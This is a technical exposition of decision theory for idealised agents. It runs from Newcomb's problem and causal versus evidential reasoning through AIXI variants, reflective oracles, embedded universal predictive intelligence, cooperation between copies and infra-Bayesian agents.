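The physicist William Newcomb invented the standard example, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent sees a transparent box that holds \$1,000 and an opaque box that holds either \$1,000,000 or nothing. It may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A predictor has already examined the agent and put the million in the opaque box only if it expected the agent to take that box alone. Suppose the predictor correctly predicts the choices of 99 per cent of the agents who take one box and 99 per cent of those who take both.

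**Evidential decision theory** judges an action by how likely each outcome is, given that the agent takes that action. **Causal decision theory** judges it by what the action brings about, so facts that the action cannot influence keep the probabilities they already had. Let $s$ be the hidden state, here whether the opaque box is full, and $U(s,a)$ the resulting utility. The two values of an action are

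$$\text{evidential: } \sum_s P(s \mid a)\,U(s,a) \qquad\qquad \text{causal: } \sum_s P(s)\,U(s,a)$$

If the agent initially thinks the box equally likely to be full or empty, the values in dollars are:

| | One box | Both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Evidential | 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000 | 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,001,000 = 11,000 |
| Causal | 0.5 × 1,000,000 = 500,000 | 0.5 × 1,000 + 0.5 × 1,001,000 = 501,000 |

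An evidential agent takes one box and a causal agent takes both. A different initial probability would change both causal values, but they would still differ by \$1,000.

The predictor can be much less accurate than this. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) derives the condition for an evidential agent to take one box. The probability that the predictor expects "both boxes" must be higher for agents who take both than for agents who take one, and the difference must exceed the ratio of the prizes, here 0.001. If the predictor is equally accurate about both groups, an accuracy just above 50.05 per cent is enough.

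Evidential reasoning looks worse in the toxoplasmosis problem. Half of all agents carry a parasite that lowers its host's utility by 10 and makes the host fond of cats. Petting a kitten adds 1. Infected agents pet it with probability 0.8 and healthy ones with probability 0.2. For an evidential agent, the expected utility is 0.8 × (−9) + 0.2 × 1 = −7 for petting and 0.2 × (−10) = −2 for not petting, so it leaves the kitten alone, even though this does nothing to cure an infection. For a causal agent the values are −4 and −5, so it pets the kitten.

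Philosophers have not settled Newcomb's problem. In a 2009 survey with 931 responses, 31.4 per cent favoured taking both boxes and 21.3 per cent favoured taking one.

### Three agents for many cycles

In *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, Tom Everitt, Jan Leike and Hutter extend both theories to agents that act over many cycles. Each agent has a model $P$, a joint probability distribution over the hidden state, its actions and its percepts. The hidden state may influence the actions as well as the percepts, as the parasite does. The model must give every action a nonzero probability, because otherwise the agent could not condition on taking it.

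The value of a policy $\pi$ follows the familiar recursion:

$$V^\pi(ha) = \sum_e p(e)\,\bigl[\,r + V^\pi(hae)\,\bigr]$$

The agents differ only in the probability $p(e)$ they use for the next percept, and so in what they believe about the hidden state:

| Agent | Probability of the next percept, $p(e)$ | Belief about the hidden state |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | $P(e \mid h, \mathrm{do}(a))$ | $P(s \mid h)$ |
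| Action-evidential | $P(e \mid ha)$ | $P(s \mid ha)$ |
| Policy-evidential | $P(e \mid ha, \pi)$ | $P(s \mid ha, \pi)$ |

The notation $\mathrm{do}(a)$, from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, means setting the action from outside the model, which cuts the link from the hidden state to the action. All three agents treat their past actions as evidence. The action-evidential agent also treats the action it is considering as evidence. The policy-evidential agent does the same with its whole plan, including what it would do in situations that may never arise. There is only one causal version because setting later actions from outside, like setting the current one, provides no evidence about the hidden state.

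Everitt and colleagues programmed all three agents and ran them on five problems:

| Problem | Causal | Action-evidential | Policy-evidential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb | both boxes | one box | one box |
| Newcomb with a contract | sign, one box | refuse, one box | refuse, one box |
| Newcomb with a chance to look | indifferent to looking, both boxes | don't look, one box | don't look, one box |
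| Kitten | pet | don't pet | don't pet |
| Kitten with a doctor | see doctor, pet | see doctor, don't pet | no doctor, don't pet |

The two evidential agents choose differently in the problem with the doctor. For a fee of 4, the doctor can remove the parasite before it does any harm. An agent that stays away from the doctor is certain to meet a kitten if it is healthy, but meets one with probability only 0.2 if it is infected. The action-evidential agent values staying away at about −4.3, so it pays the fee. The policy-evidential agent already counts its plan not to pet a kitten as a sign of health, although it has not met one. It therefore values staying away at about −3.5 and doesn't pay, even though its plan does nothing to reduce the risk.

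### Conflicts between earlier and later choices

The recursion makes all three agents consistent in the sense that each correctly foresees what it will later want to do. But an agent may still wish its later self would choose differently.

In the version of Newcomb's problem with a contract, the causal agent's choice depends on when the contract is offered. Before the predictor makes its prediction, the agent can pay \$300,000 to sign a contract that fines it \$2,000 for taking both boxes. The fine makes taking one box the better choice, so the predictor will fill the opaque box if the agent signs. Signing is worth \$700,000 and refusing is worth \$501,000, so the agent signs. If someone offered it the same contract after the prediction, it would refuse, because signing could no longer affect the contents of the box.

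The evidential agents have a problem when they can look into the opaque box before choosing. Under the policy-evidential formula, looking and then taking one box whatever is inside has a value of \$990,000, as high as any plan. But once the agent has looked, its choice gives no further evidence about the contents. Taking both boxes is then worth \$1,001,000 instead of \$1,000,000 if the box is full, and \$1,000 instead of nothing if it is empty. The agent would abandon its plan, so Everitt and colleagues exclude it.

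Both evidential agents therefore prefer not to look. The action-evidential agent assigns looking a value of \$501,000 and would pay up to \$489,000 to keep the box closed. The policy-evidential agent assigns looking a value of \$11,000 and would pay up to \$979,000 to keep the box closed. For AIXI, by contrast, free information never has a negative value.

The same consistency requirement stops a policy-evidential agent from trying to make rain less likely by planning to do something very out of character if it rains. Once it rained, the odd action would usually not be the best one, so the agent cannot count on carrying out the plan.

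### Which kind of agent is AIXI?

AIXI weights each candidate environment's prediction by $w_\nu(h)$, which does not depend on the action under consideration. If the candidate environments are treated as hidden states, these weights correspond to the causal agent's belief $P(s \mid h)$. AIXI is stricter than the causal agent of Everitt and colleagues, because its past actions do not change the weights either. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) similarly describes Self-AIXI, under one definition of its action values, as a kind of one-step causal decision theorist.

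It would be natural to conclude that AIXI takes both boxes. If its only candidates are "the box is full" and "the box is empty", it does. But a third candidate, C, simply returns \$1,000,000 with probability 0.99 after "one box" and \$1,000 with probability 0.99 after "both boxes", with the other outcome in the remaining cases. This is a legitimate environment for AIXI, since each percept depends only on the past. Suppose C has weight $q$ and the other two candidates share the rest equally. One box is then the better choice in a single game if

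$$990{,}000\,q + 500{,}000\,(1-q) > 11{,}000\,q + 501{,}000\,(1-q)$$

which holds when $q$ exceeds 1/980. An AIXI that has watched itself play this game many times, and has tried both choices, could easily give C that much weight.

So AIXI reasons causally, but its candidates determine how percepts depend on actions. A candidate need not represent when the predictor filled the box, so it can treat the contents as depending on AIXI's choice. Everitt and colleagues noticed the same ambiguity in their own framework. If a modeller moves all the uncertainty from the hidden state into chance events, the causal agent makes the same choices as the action-evidential one, and nobody has a general principle for where the uncertainty belongs. If AIXI sees the contents of the box before choosing, no candidate can treat them as depending on its choice, because a percept cannot depend on a later action.

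### An AIXI that predicts itself

Wyeth and Hutter, in their paper on embeddedness failures, study the most direct way to make AIXI treat actions and percepts alike. **Joint AIXI** reads its history $a_1e_1a_2e_2\ldots$ as a single sequence and predicts all of it with Solomonoff's universal mixture $\xi_U$. Each hypothesis $\nu$ now also gives a probability to the agent's next action. The agent then plans with the percept probabilities that result:

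$$\xi_U(e \mid ha) = \sum_\nu w_\nu(ha)\,\nu(e \mid ha), \qquad w_\nu(ha) = \frac{w_\nu\,\nu(ha)}{\xi_U(ha)} = w_\nu(h)\,\frac{\nu(a \mid h)}{\xi_U(a \mid h)}$$

The last fraction is new. When joint AIXI considers an action, this fraction raises the weight of each hypothesis that gave the action a higher probability than the mixture did, and lowers the weight of each that gave it a lower one.

In the earlier choice, a safe action pays 0.6 and a risky one pays 1 in environment A and 0 in B, with equal weights and one cycle left. AIXI values the risky action at 0.5 and plays safe. Now suppose that A assigns probability 0.8 to the agent taking the risky action, and B assigns 0.2. When joint AIXI considers the risky action, the weight of A rises to 0.5 × 0.8 / 0.5 = 0.8, so it values the action at 0.8 and takes it. This is a good decision if somebody predicted the choice and set the payoffs to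 match. If the link works like the parasite, an agent that always reasons this way will still be in A only half the time, and will earn 0.1 less on average than by playing safe.

Joint AIXI is thus a kind of action-evidential agent. It plans ahead, but it does not use its planned later actions as evidence. Its actions shift its beliefs about the world only because some hypotheses link its choices to the rest of the world. If the policy and the environment were independent under the prior, an action would shift only the weights of the policies, and the percept probabilities would again equal AIXI's up to a constant factor.

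Wyeth and Hutter also mention a hybrid, which turns each joint hypothesis into an environment and then mixes those environments. Its weights depend only on how well the hypotheses predicted percepts. It dominates both AIXI's mixture and joint AIXI's, and seems to give some weight to both evidential and causal reasoning while updating those weights by a causal standard.

### Can joint AIXI learn that the world copies its actions?

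The simplest test is an environment that returns each action as the next percept, 0 after 0 and 1 after 1. AIXI's mixture contains this environment with some fixed weight, so by dominance its total prediction error is finite whatever actions the agent takes. A hypothesis for joint AIXI must also predict the actions, and there may be no hypothesis that does so well.

*Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, 2011) shows that this can prevent learning. It constructs an infinite sequence in which every even bit repeats the bit before it, but the universal predictor's probability for the repeated bit does not converge to 1. Wyeth and Hutter read the odd bits as actions and the even bits as percepts, so each percept copies the action before it. For some sequence of actions, joint AIXI's mixture keeps underestimating the probability of the copy, and the combined probability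 it gives to the correct percepts falls to zero.

The construction uses programs that stop printing. An adversary picks a number $n$ and builds a string while watching the rising estimates of the universal prior. Whenever the estimate for adding some bit exceeds $2^{-n}$, the adversary adds the opposite bit. Each such step excludes at least $2^{-n}$ of the total probability, so the process must stop, and then either continuation has a probability of at most $2^{-n}$. But a program that encodes $n$ can run the same process and print the same string, so the string has a probability of roughly $2^{-K(n)}$, which is far larger. Almost all of that probability belongs to programs that print the string and then stop printing. For $n = 20$, ignoring constants, the predictor assigns a probability of less than one in a thousand to another bit following. The adversary joins such strings together for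 ever larger $n$ and uses the result as the agent's actions.

Several facts limit the importance of this result. The missing probability goes to the possibility that the sequence stops, not to the wrong percept. Lattimore and colleagues note that the probability of the correct bit never falls below some positive constant. They also prove that if the probabilities of 0 and 1 are rescaled to sum to 1 at every step, the predictor's probability for the repeated bit does converge to 1. The same holds for bits fixed by any computable rule, however irregular the other bits are. Wyeth and Hutter use this to prove that, with rescaling, joint AIXI's predictions converge to the actual percepts in every deterministic computable environment, whatever actions the agent takes, as long as the percepts never stop.

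The harmful actions are also unusual in that no program can generate them. If the agent tossed a coin for each action, or followed any computable policy, Solomonoff's convergence theorem would apply to the whole history, and the agent would learn the copying rule with probability 1. In *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, Bruno Bauwens and German Kuznetsov add that the failure may occur only for some choices of the universal semimeasure.

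Joint AIXI's actions come from its own planning, for which no program is known, so the convergence theorem does not apply to them. But nobody has shown that an agent pursuing reward would produce the adversary's sequence. Wyeth and Hutter leave open whether joint AIXI behaves well in reasonable environments. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* points out that they introduced the agent to illustrate failures of this approach, not as a good solution.

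Even with rescaling, joint AIXI may have a drawback. Bauwens and Kuznetsov proved in 2026 that the errors on repeated bits can add up to infinity even though they shrink to zero. The sum can grow about as fast as $\log N / \log\log N$ after $N$ bits, which is extremely slow. For AIXI's own kind of mixture, the sum stays below about $0.69\,k$ plus a constant if a $k$-bit program computes the rule. If the sum is infinite, the predictor can assign a probability of nearly 1 to the next bit being a copy and still predict that the copying will fail some day.

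The positive theorem does not cover percepts that would follow untried actions, or environments that involve chance. For such environments, the question is still open for the ordinary predictor. In *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, Kusum (2026) proves convergence for a predictor that can consult a reflective oracle.

### The case for each kind of agent

An evidential theorist can argue from the payoffs, since agents who take one box leave with \$990,000 on average and agents who take both leave with \$11,000. Everitt and colleagues take this argument seriously because they judge agents by how much utility they obtain. The argument is even stronger when the predictor is a copy of the agent. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma between identical deterministic programs. Each receives 2 if both cooperate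 and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it receives 3 and the other receives 0. If the other program cooperates with probability $p$, a causal agent values cooperating at $2p$ and defecting at $2p + 1$, so it defects. Its copy does the same, and each receives 1 instead of the 2 it would have received if both had cooperated.

The causal theorist replies that the money is already in the box or it isn't, and that a friend who could see inside would advise taking both boxes in either case. Treating choices as news also makes an agent easy to exploit. In an example from Soares and Fallenstein, a trading program would lose \$150 million if a certain scandal broke, and the probability of the scandal is 0.4 per cent. An honest researcher knows whether there is a scandal and can predict the program perfectly. The researcher asks the program for \$100 million only if there is no scandal and it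 will pay, or if there is a scandal and it won't. An evidential agent that receives the request pays, because paying is then proof that there is no scandal. Its expected loss is 0.996 × 100 + 0.004 × 150 = \$100.2 million. A causal agent refuses, and its expected loss is \$0.6 million.

Neal argues in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (2026) that causal theory can handle even a nearly perfect predictor. A moderately accurate predictor could rely on statistical patterns, in which case taking both boxes is right. Near-perfect accuracy, Neal argues, would require simulating the agent's thoughts. The agent could not then tell whether it was the original or the simulation, and if it were the simulation, its choice would determine what goes into the box. A causal agent that takes this possibility seriously takes one box. This is a good answer for people, but it is less clear that it covers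 programs, because a researcher might be able to prove what a program will choose from its source code without running it.

**Updateless decision theory** responds to a problem shared by causal and evidential agents, which both regret being able to reconsider. The causal agent pays \$300,000 for a contract, and the evidential agents pay to keep a box closed. An updateless agent acts on the policy that looked best before it observed anything. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) separates this into two necessary changes. The agent must choose a rule for deciding instead of a single decision, and it must stop conditioning on what it has observed. Such an agent can look into the opaque box and still take only that box, so it needs no contract and has no reason to avoid information. In the 1 per cent of cases where the predictor was wrong, it takes a box it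 can see is empty and leaves the visible \$1,000.

Demski and Garrabrant illustrate the theory with a card game that doesn't need a predictor like Newcomb's. Alice draws a card that is high or low with equal probability, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states a probability $p$ that the card is high, and Alice loses $p^2$. If the card is low, showing it reduces her loss to zero. But if Bob knows that she always shows low cards, he concludes that a hidden card is high, so she loses 1 whenever she draws a high card, or 0.5 on average. If she never shows a card, Bob states 0.5 and she always loses 0.25. An updateless Alice therefore keeps a low card hidden, although showing it would be better for her at that moment.

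The theorem that an agent can plan one action at a time also fails in this game. Hutter's proof that working backwards finds the best policy requires each term of the sum to involve only the action for its own percept. Here, what Alice loses with a high card depends on what she would have done with a low one. None of AIXI's candidate environments can describe that dependence directly, because their percepts depend on the actions in the history and not on the policy that chose them. Demski and Garrabrant's main reservation about the updateless approach is that the earlier self must foresee every possible situation. AIXI can do this by definition, but an agent smaller than its world cannot.

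## Can the theory be changed so that the agent is part of its world?

An agent that is part of its world needs hypotheses about worlds that contain agents like itself. AIXI lacks them because its hypotheses are programs, and no program computes AIXI's actions. Adding AIXI to the list of hypotheses does not help, as the game of matching pennies shows. Two players each show heads or tails at the same moment. One player, the matcher, receives 1 if the coins agree, and the other, the mismatcher, receives 1 if they differ.

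Suppose each player starts with two hypotheses about the other, "always heads" and "always tails". The matcher's best policy is to watch the first coin and copy it from then on. The mismatcher has no hypothesis for this policy. If we add one, the mismatcher may do best by showing heads once and tails afterwards, and the matcher has no hypothesis for that. Each addition to one player's list can change that player's best policy to one that the other's list lacks. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* describes the solution as a fixed point, a class of hypotheses that already contains the best policies of agents who use that class.

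### An oracle that covers its own users

Giving programs access to an oracle enlarges the class of hypotheses, but most oracles cannot answer questions about the programs that use them. The halting oracle correctly determines whether any ordinary program will stop, but not whether a program that consults the oracle will stop. A stronger oracle could cover those programs, but not the programs that consult the stronger oracle, and the same problem recurs at every further level.

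In 2015, Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced the **reflective oracle**, which can answer questions about programs that use the oracle itself. One can ask it whether a program $T$, run on an input $h$ with access to the same oracle, outputs 1 with probability greater than a number $p$.

The danger is a program that queries the oracle about its own output and then does the opposite. For example, a program might query whether its probability of outputting 1 is greater than 1/2, then output 0 after a yes and 1 after a no. If the oracle always answers yes, that probability is 0, and if the oracle always answers no, it is 1, so the oracle is wrong in both cases. But if the oracle answers yes or no with equal probability, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2. This is neither above nor below the threshold, so neither answer is false. If the threshold is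 0.3 instead, the oracle must answer yes with probability 0.7, so that the program outputs 1 with probability 0.3.

The definition permits random answers only there. For every program $T$ and input $h$ there must be a number $q$ such that

$$P(T \text{ outputs } 1) \;\le\; q \;\le\; 1 - P(T \text{ outputs } 0)$$

The oracle answers yes whenever $p < q$ and no whenever $p > q$. When $p = q$, it may answer at random, with any fixed probability of yes.

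If $T$ always finishes, the two ends of the inequality are equal, and $q$ is the probability that $T$ outputs 1. If $T$ instead outputs 1 with probability 0.5, outputs 0 with probability 0.3 and otherwise runs forever, $q$ can be anything from 0.5 to 0.7. The oracle in effect divides the missing 0.2 between the two outputs, and the definition doesn't specify the proportion. A program can find $q$ by asking the oracle first about 1/2, then about 1/4 or 3/4, and so on. Ten questions are enough to find $q$ to within a thousandth.

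Fallenstein and colleagues proved that a single oracle can meet these conditions for all programs at once, even though changing one of its answers may change what many programs do.

### Matching pennies between two oracle users

Suppose first that both players know the rules and each other's programs. Instead of running the other's program, which would never finish, each needs to ask the reflective oracle only one question:

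- The matcher asks whether the mismatcher shows heads with probability greater than 1/2. After a yes it shows heads, and otherwise tails.
- The mismatcher asks the same about the matcher. After a yes it shows tails, and otherwise heads.

If the mismatcher showed heads with probability above 1/2, the matcher would always show heads. The mismatcher would then always show tails, which contradicts the assumption. A probability below 1/2 leads to a similar contradiction, so the probability must be 1/2. The matcher must also show heads with probability 1/2, because otherwise the mismatcher would always show the same side. The only consistent oracle answers both questions with a fair coin toss, and each player wins half the time.

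This is the game's **Nash equilibrium**, in which neither player can gain by changing policy alone. The oracle's random answers also match the equilibrium when the payoffs are lopsided. If the matcher receives 3 for two heads but still 1 for two tails, it prefers heads when the mismatcher's probability of heads exceeds 1/4, so it asks the oracle whether it does. The oracle now has to answer yes to the matcher with probability 1/2 and to the mismatcher with probability 3/4. The matcher then shows heads half the time and the mismatcher a quarter of the time, which is the equilibrium of the new game.

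In games with several equilibria, the oracle also determines which equilibrium the agents play. Suppose two drivers meet on a narrow road and want to keep to the same side. Each asks the oracle whether the other keeps left with probability above 1/2, and keeps left if the answer is yes and right if it is no. An oracle can consistently answer yes to both or no to both, so the side they drive on depends on which oracle they share. If they had different oracles, they could crash. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* acknowledges this as a limitation, because the agents rely on consistent answers that somebody has in effect worked out in advance.

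### An agent among its own hypotheses

A player who doesn't know its opponent has to learn. In 2015, Fallenstein, Nate Soares and Taylor used the oracle to build a version of AIXI that can do so, reflective AIXI. The construction runs as follows:

1. The candidate environments are all programs that can consult the oracle. The oracle's numbers $q$ fill in any missing probability.
2. The agent weights these candidates as usual. It can find each candidate's probabilities by questioning the oracle, so a program with the oracle can calculate the mixture as closely as it likes.
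3. The agent plans with the Bellman recursion. To choose between actions $a$ and $b$, with values between 0 and 1, it asks about a program that outputs 1 with probability $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,(V(a) - V(b))$, and sets the threshold at 1/2. If the values are 0.8 and 0.6, the probability is 0.6, the answer is yes, and the agent takes $a$.
4. The agent is now itself a program that consults the oracle. A world that consists of computable rules and one or more such agents is also such a program, so it was on the list in step 1 and has a positive weight.

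Ties are a problem for exact AIXI but not in step 3. When two actions tie for best, the oracle may answer at random, but either choice is optimal.

Jan Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein proved in 2016 that some reflective oracle is limit computable. A program can therefore approximate reflective AIXI in the limit, which nobody has shown for exact AIXI. Wyeth and Hutter call the approach excellent and perhaps underappreciated, mainly for this reason. Reflective AIXI is easier to approximate even though its class of hypotheses is larger. This is probably because the oracle may divide missing probability and break ties in any consistent way, and AIXI's definition is most demanding on these two points.

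### What the agents learn about each other

If an agent's hypotheses contain a grain of truth, the earlier bounds on prediction errors also apply to its predictions of opponents. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that Bayesian players whose hypotheses meet this condition eventually play almost as in a Nash equilibrium. Their theorem covers repeated games in which players know their own rewards and see each other's moves. It did not show whether any large class of hypotheses meets the condition, but the reflective oracle provides one.

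If the players also have to learn the rules, Bayesian reasoning is no longer enough. Suppose the mismatcher receives 1 for winning and 0.1 for losing, and is 99 per cent sure that showing tails would end all its rewards. It shows heads forever, and the matcher learns this and wins every round. The mismatcher gets 0.1 per round instead of the 0.55 it would average in equilibrium. But it expects at most a hundredth of the maximum reward from trying tails, so it never learns that tails is safe. This is another case of a dogmatic prior, and it can occur even when the prior contains a grain of truth.

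Leike therefore turned to Thompson sampling, which sometimes acts as if a less probable environment were the true one. Agents that use it over a limit computable class with a grain of truth converge to $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibria, where no player can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by changing only its own policy. This holds in every computable multi-agent environment, even if none of the agents knows the rules at the start. It is probably the strongest result about such agents, but the extra exploration has the dangers described earlier.

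In their 2025 paper on limit-computable grains of truth, Cole Wyeth, Hutter, Leike and Taylor returned to the subject and applied reflective oracles to Self-AIXI, an agent that predicts its own later actions instead of planning them. Self-AIXI's designers had assumed that its class of hypotheses included its own policy, but had not shown that such a class exists. The oracle provides one, and because at least one reflective oracle is limit computable, the construction can still be approximated.

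All these agents still treat their actions as inputs. Their hypotheses can include a copy of the agent as the other player, but the agent does not treat its own choice as evidence about what the copy will do.

### Hypotheses about whole universes

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* removes the separation between the agent and its world. Its agents have hypotheses about **universes**. A universe is a rule that gives the probabilities of both the agent's next action and the next percept. Let $\rho$ be the weighted mixture of all universes. Then $\rho(a \mid h)$ is the agent's prediction of its own action, and $\rho(e \mid ha)$ is its prediction of the percept that follows.

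Joint AIXI has a mixture of the same form, but its class of hypotheses does not cover its own actions. Here an oracle makes it possible to include them. The agent is one of the programs that generate universes, so the true universe has a positive weight, and the agent's predictions of both itself and its surroundings converge to the true probabilities with probability 1.

The agent still needs $\rho(e \mid ha)$ for actions it will not take, and this is undefined if the action has probability zero. The paper therefore requires $\rho$ to give every finite history a positive probability. Including one universe in which everything happens at random ensures this. In the five-and-ten problem, the agent is then never certain which bill it will take, so the misleading proof does not arise. But the value of the untaken bill depends on the unlikely universes that contain an agent that takes it, and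 those may be strange. Deviating from its usual policy can by itself convince an agent that it lives in a universe with low rewards.

The paper offers two oracles for this construction, the reflective oracle and a new one. The new oracle answers whether the mixture $\rho$ gives the next bit $b$ a probability greater than $p$ after history $h$. It leaves missing probability out of the mixture instead of dividing it arbitrarily, which is closer to Solomonoff's original predictor. But all agents must share one prior, and each may ask only a limited number of questions per action. This limit rules out exact planning over an infinite future, so the agents plan a finite number of steps ahead and tolerate small errors. If the number of steps grows to infinity and the errors shrink to zero, the results about long-run behaviour still hold, up to an arbitrarily small loss.

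### Cooperation between similar agents

The universe hypothesis matters most when an agent meets something that thinks the way it does. In the paper's main example, two identical agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly, with the same payoffs as before, but each cares only about the current round. Neither knows that the other is a copy. Each initially assigns probability $\alpha$ to the other being a copy, and otherwise assumes that the other's policy is drawn independently from some class.

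Let $m_k$ be the probability that a policy from this class defects in each of the first $k$ rounds against an opponent who also defects. After $k$ rounds of mutual defection, the probability that the other agent is a copy is

$$\beta = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha + (1-\alpha)\,m_k}$$

A copy does whatever the agent does, so the agent gets 2 if it cooperates with a copy and 1 if it defects. Against an independent opponent, defecting always brings 1 more than cooperating. If the opponent is a copy with probability $\beta$, the expected gain from cooperating rather than defecting is $\beta - (1-\beta)$, so the agent cooperates when $\beta$ exceeds 1/2.

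Suppose that 5 per cent of the policies in the class always defect, and that in each round half of the others that have only defected so far cooperate for the first time. Then $m_k = 0.05 + 0.95 \times 2^{-k}$. If $\alpha$ is 0.1, $\beta$ is about 0.40 after three rounds and 0.504 after four, so the agents defect four times and cooperate from the fifth round on. Their matching defections raise $\beta$ because two strangers would probably have made different moves by then. But if $\alpha$ is below about 0.048, $\beta$ never reaches 1/2, and the agents defect forever.

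The paper argues that Occam's razor favours a large $\alpha$, since a universe with two identical agents takes about half as many bits to describe as one with two different agents of similar complexity. This is right for any particular pair, but there are vastly more ways for two agents to differ than to be the same. When all the pairs are added up, $\alpha$ depends on how many more bits it takes to specify "the other agent is a copy" than "the other agent is drawn independently". That difference depends on the choice of universal machine, which can therefore determine whether the agents cooperate. In the example, they learn to cooperate if the difference is three bits ($\alpha = 1/9$) but never do if it is five ($\alpha = 1/33$).

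A related theorem does hold for every universal machine. If a policy takes 1,000 bits to describe, and an environment containing a copy of it also takes 1,000, a universe with both may take only slightly more than 1,000. The universal prior gives this universe far more weight than it would if the agent and its environment were independent. The paper proves that the ratio of these two weights has no upper bound across policies and environments. An agent that starts from Solomonoff's prior over universes therefore always treats its own policy as evidence about the rest of the world.

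### New equilibria

Nash's definition assumes that if one player deviates, the others carry on as before. This is a poor assumption about copies. The paper replaces it with two notions:

- In a **subjective embedded equilibrium**, each agent's policy is best given its own beliefs, which may treat its action as evidence about the others, and nothing that happens contradicts those beliefs.
- In an **embedded equilibrium**, the agents also share one account of how their policies are related, and use it to judge what would follow from a deviation.

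Mutual cooperation between copies is an equilibrium in both senses, though not a Nash equilibrium. The paper proves that in repeated games with known rewards and visible moves, agents with a grain of truth come arbitrarily close to a subjective embedded equilibrium. If the agents all have the same mixture, their behaviour also comes arbitrarily close to that of an approximate embedded equilibrium.

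In more general environments the guarantee rules out almost nothing. Any set of deterministic policies, however bad, is a subjective embedded equilibrium under some beliefs, because an agent can believe anything about actions it never tries. Subjective embedded equilibrium also no longer permits more than the older notion, in which an agent treats its actions as inputs. Such an agent can also cooperate, because it can believe that the opponent copies its move and that its own cooperation therefore causes the opponent's. This belief is false, since the opponent moves at the same moment, but nothing the agent sees will refute it.

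Predicting oneself is therefore not strictly necessary for cooperation, but it gives the agent a true description of its situation and a reason to take the possibility of a copy seriously from the start. The drawback is that these agents cooperate with a copy because they reason as the action-evidential agent does, and the same reasoning may lead them to leave the kitten alone in the toxoplasmosis problem.

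### An agent that is only bits

In 2012, Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring removed the interface between agent and world. In the most extreme of their models, one machine computes the universe, and the agent is a collection of bits on that machine's tape. The agent has no protected memory and no separate channels for actions, percepts or rewards. The universe's rules run the agent and can overwrite it like anything else on the tape.

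This model does not distinguish the agent's actions from other changes on the tape, so Orseau and Ring cannot judge the agent by its actions. They instead ask which string of bits, up to a given length, leads to the highest expected utility if somebody places it in the world at the start. The model needs no special hypothesis for an anvil that crushes the computer, because the anvil just changes the bits.

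Wyeth and Hutter grant that this definition seems to capture all the problems of embeddedness, but they doubt that it is a useful theory of intelligence because it assumes so little. Their doubt is fair, since with 1,000 bits there are $2^{1000}$ strings to compare, and the definition ranks them without describing a good one. AIXI's formula at least separates learning from planning, which is why researchers could approximate each part. Orseau and Ring's choice also takes place outside the world, because the formula is used by a designer with unlimited computing power and no body, rather than by the agent.

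### Hypotheses that cover only part of the truth

Reflective oracles enlarge the class of hypotheses until it contains the truth. Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began to develop in 2020, instead makes each hypothesis a set of probability distributions. The agent values each policy by its worst expected result over the set. A hypothesis is correct if its set contains the true distribution, so the agent doesn't need a complete description of the world. A hypothesis can describe one regularity and leave everything else open.

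This helps with the earlier example of the fair coin, where a mixture of two false hypotheses switched between them forever. The single hypothesis "each bit has a chance of between 30 and 70 per cent of being a 1" is true of the fair coin. Under this hypothesis, a bet that pays 1 if the next bit is a 1 is always worth 0.3, and the agent will earn at least that on average.

This approach makes the agent cautious. If the agent can have 0.4 for certain instead of the bet, it will always take the 0.4, although the bet is worth 0.5. The approach also still requires some hypothesis to contain the truth. This is much weaker than requiring a complete description of the world, but a set wide enough to be safe may guarantee too little to guide a choice. Kosoy later extended the approach to infra-Bayesian physicalism, which aims to describe the world without giving the agent a special place in it. Wyeth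 and Hutter class this among the more extreme departures from Hutter's framework.

### Recursion, limited computation and self-modification

The four approaches keep different parts of Hutter's theory:

| Approach | Bellman recursion | Limited computation | Self-modification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflective AIXI | unchanged | not handled | unclear |
| Embedded universal predictive intelligence | kept, but actions count as evidence | only limits on planning and oracle questions | open problem |
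| Orseau and Ring's agent of bits | no recursion over the agent's actions | part of the definition | part of the definition |
| Infra-Bayesianism | needs a more elaborate update | partial hypotheses may help | not handled by the basic theory |

The ordinary recursion can fail for infra-Bayesian agents because the worst case for a whole plan may differ from the sum of the worst cases for its steps. Suppose the chance of a 1 is unknown, between 30 and 70 per cent, but the same for two bits, and each correct bet pays 1. An agent that bets on a 1 and then on a 0 has an expected total of 1, whatever the chance is. Taking the worst case separately at each step gives only 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6, so the agent would wrongly refuse the bets if it could instead get a certain 0.4 per step. Kosoy and Appel's update avoids this by keeping track of what each distribution predicted for the outcomes that did not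 occur, so that later choices fit the original plan.

Agents that predict themselves have a choice about where the recursion stops. They can plan $k$ steps ahead and assume that they will then behave as $\rho$ predicts:

$$Q_1(ha) = \sum_e \rho(e \mid ha)\,\bigl[\,r + \gamma\,V_\rho(hae)\,\bigr], \qquad Q_k(ha) = \sum_e \rho(e \mid ha)\,\bigl[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_{k-1}(hae\,a')\,\bigr]$$

Here $V_\rho$ is the value of continuing as predicted. Ideally, the agent learns to predict its own one-step planning, so that one further step amounts to planning two steps ahead, then three, and so on. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proves that this can fail for every fixed $k$. Under a suitable dogmatic prior, the agent never approaches even the policy that is best according to its own beliefs. The proof also covers Self-AIXI and refutes its designers' conjecture that only exotic classes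 of hypotheses would cause problems.

If the world can change the agent, however, planning further ahead can lead to worse decisions. In the earlier investment example, a surge made the agent go right after investing. An agent with $k = 1$ can learn to predict this, as Self-AIXI could, and then correctly takes instead of investing. With $k = 2$, the agent may know that it always goes right after a surge, but the formula still maximizes over its next action, so the agent values investing at 0.86, invests, and goes right again.
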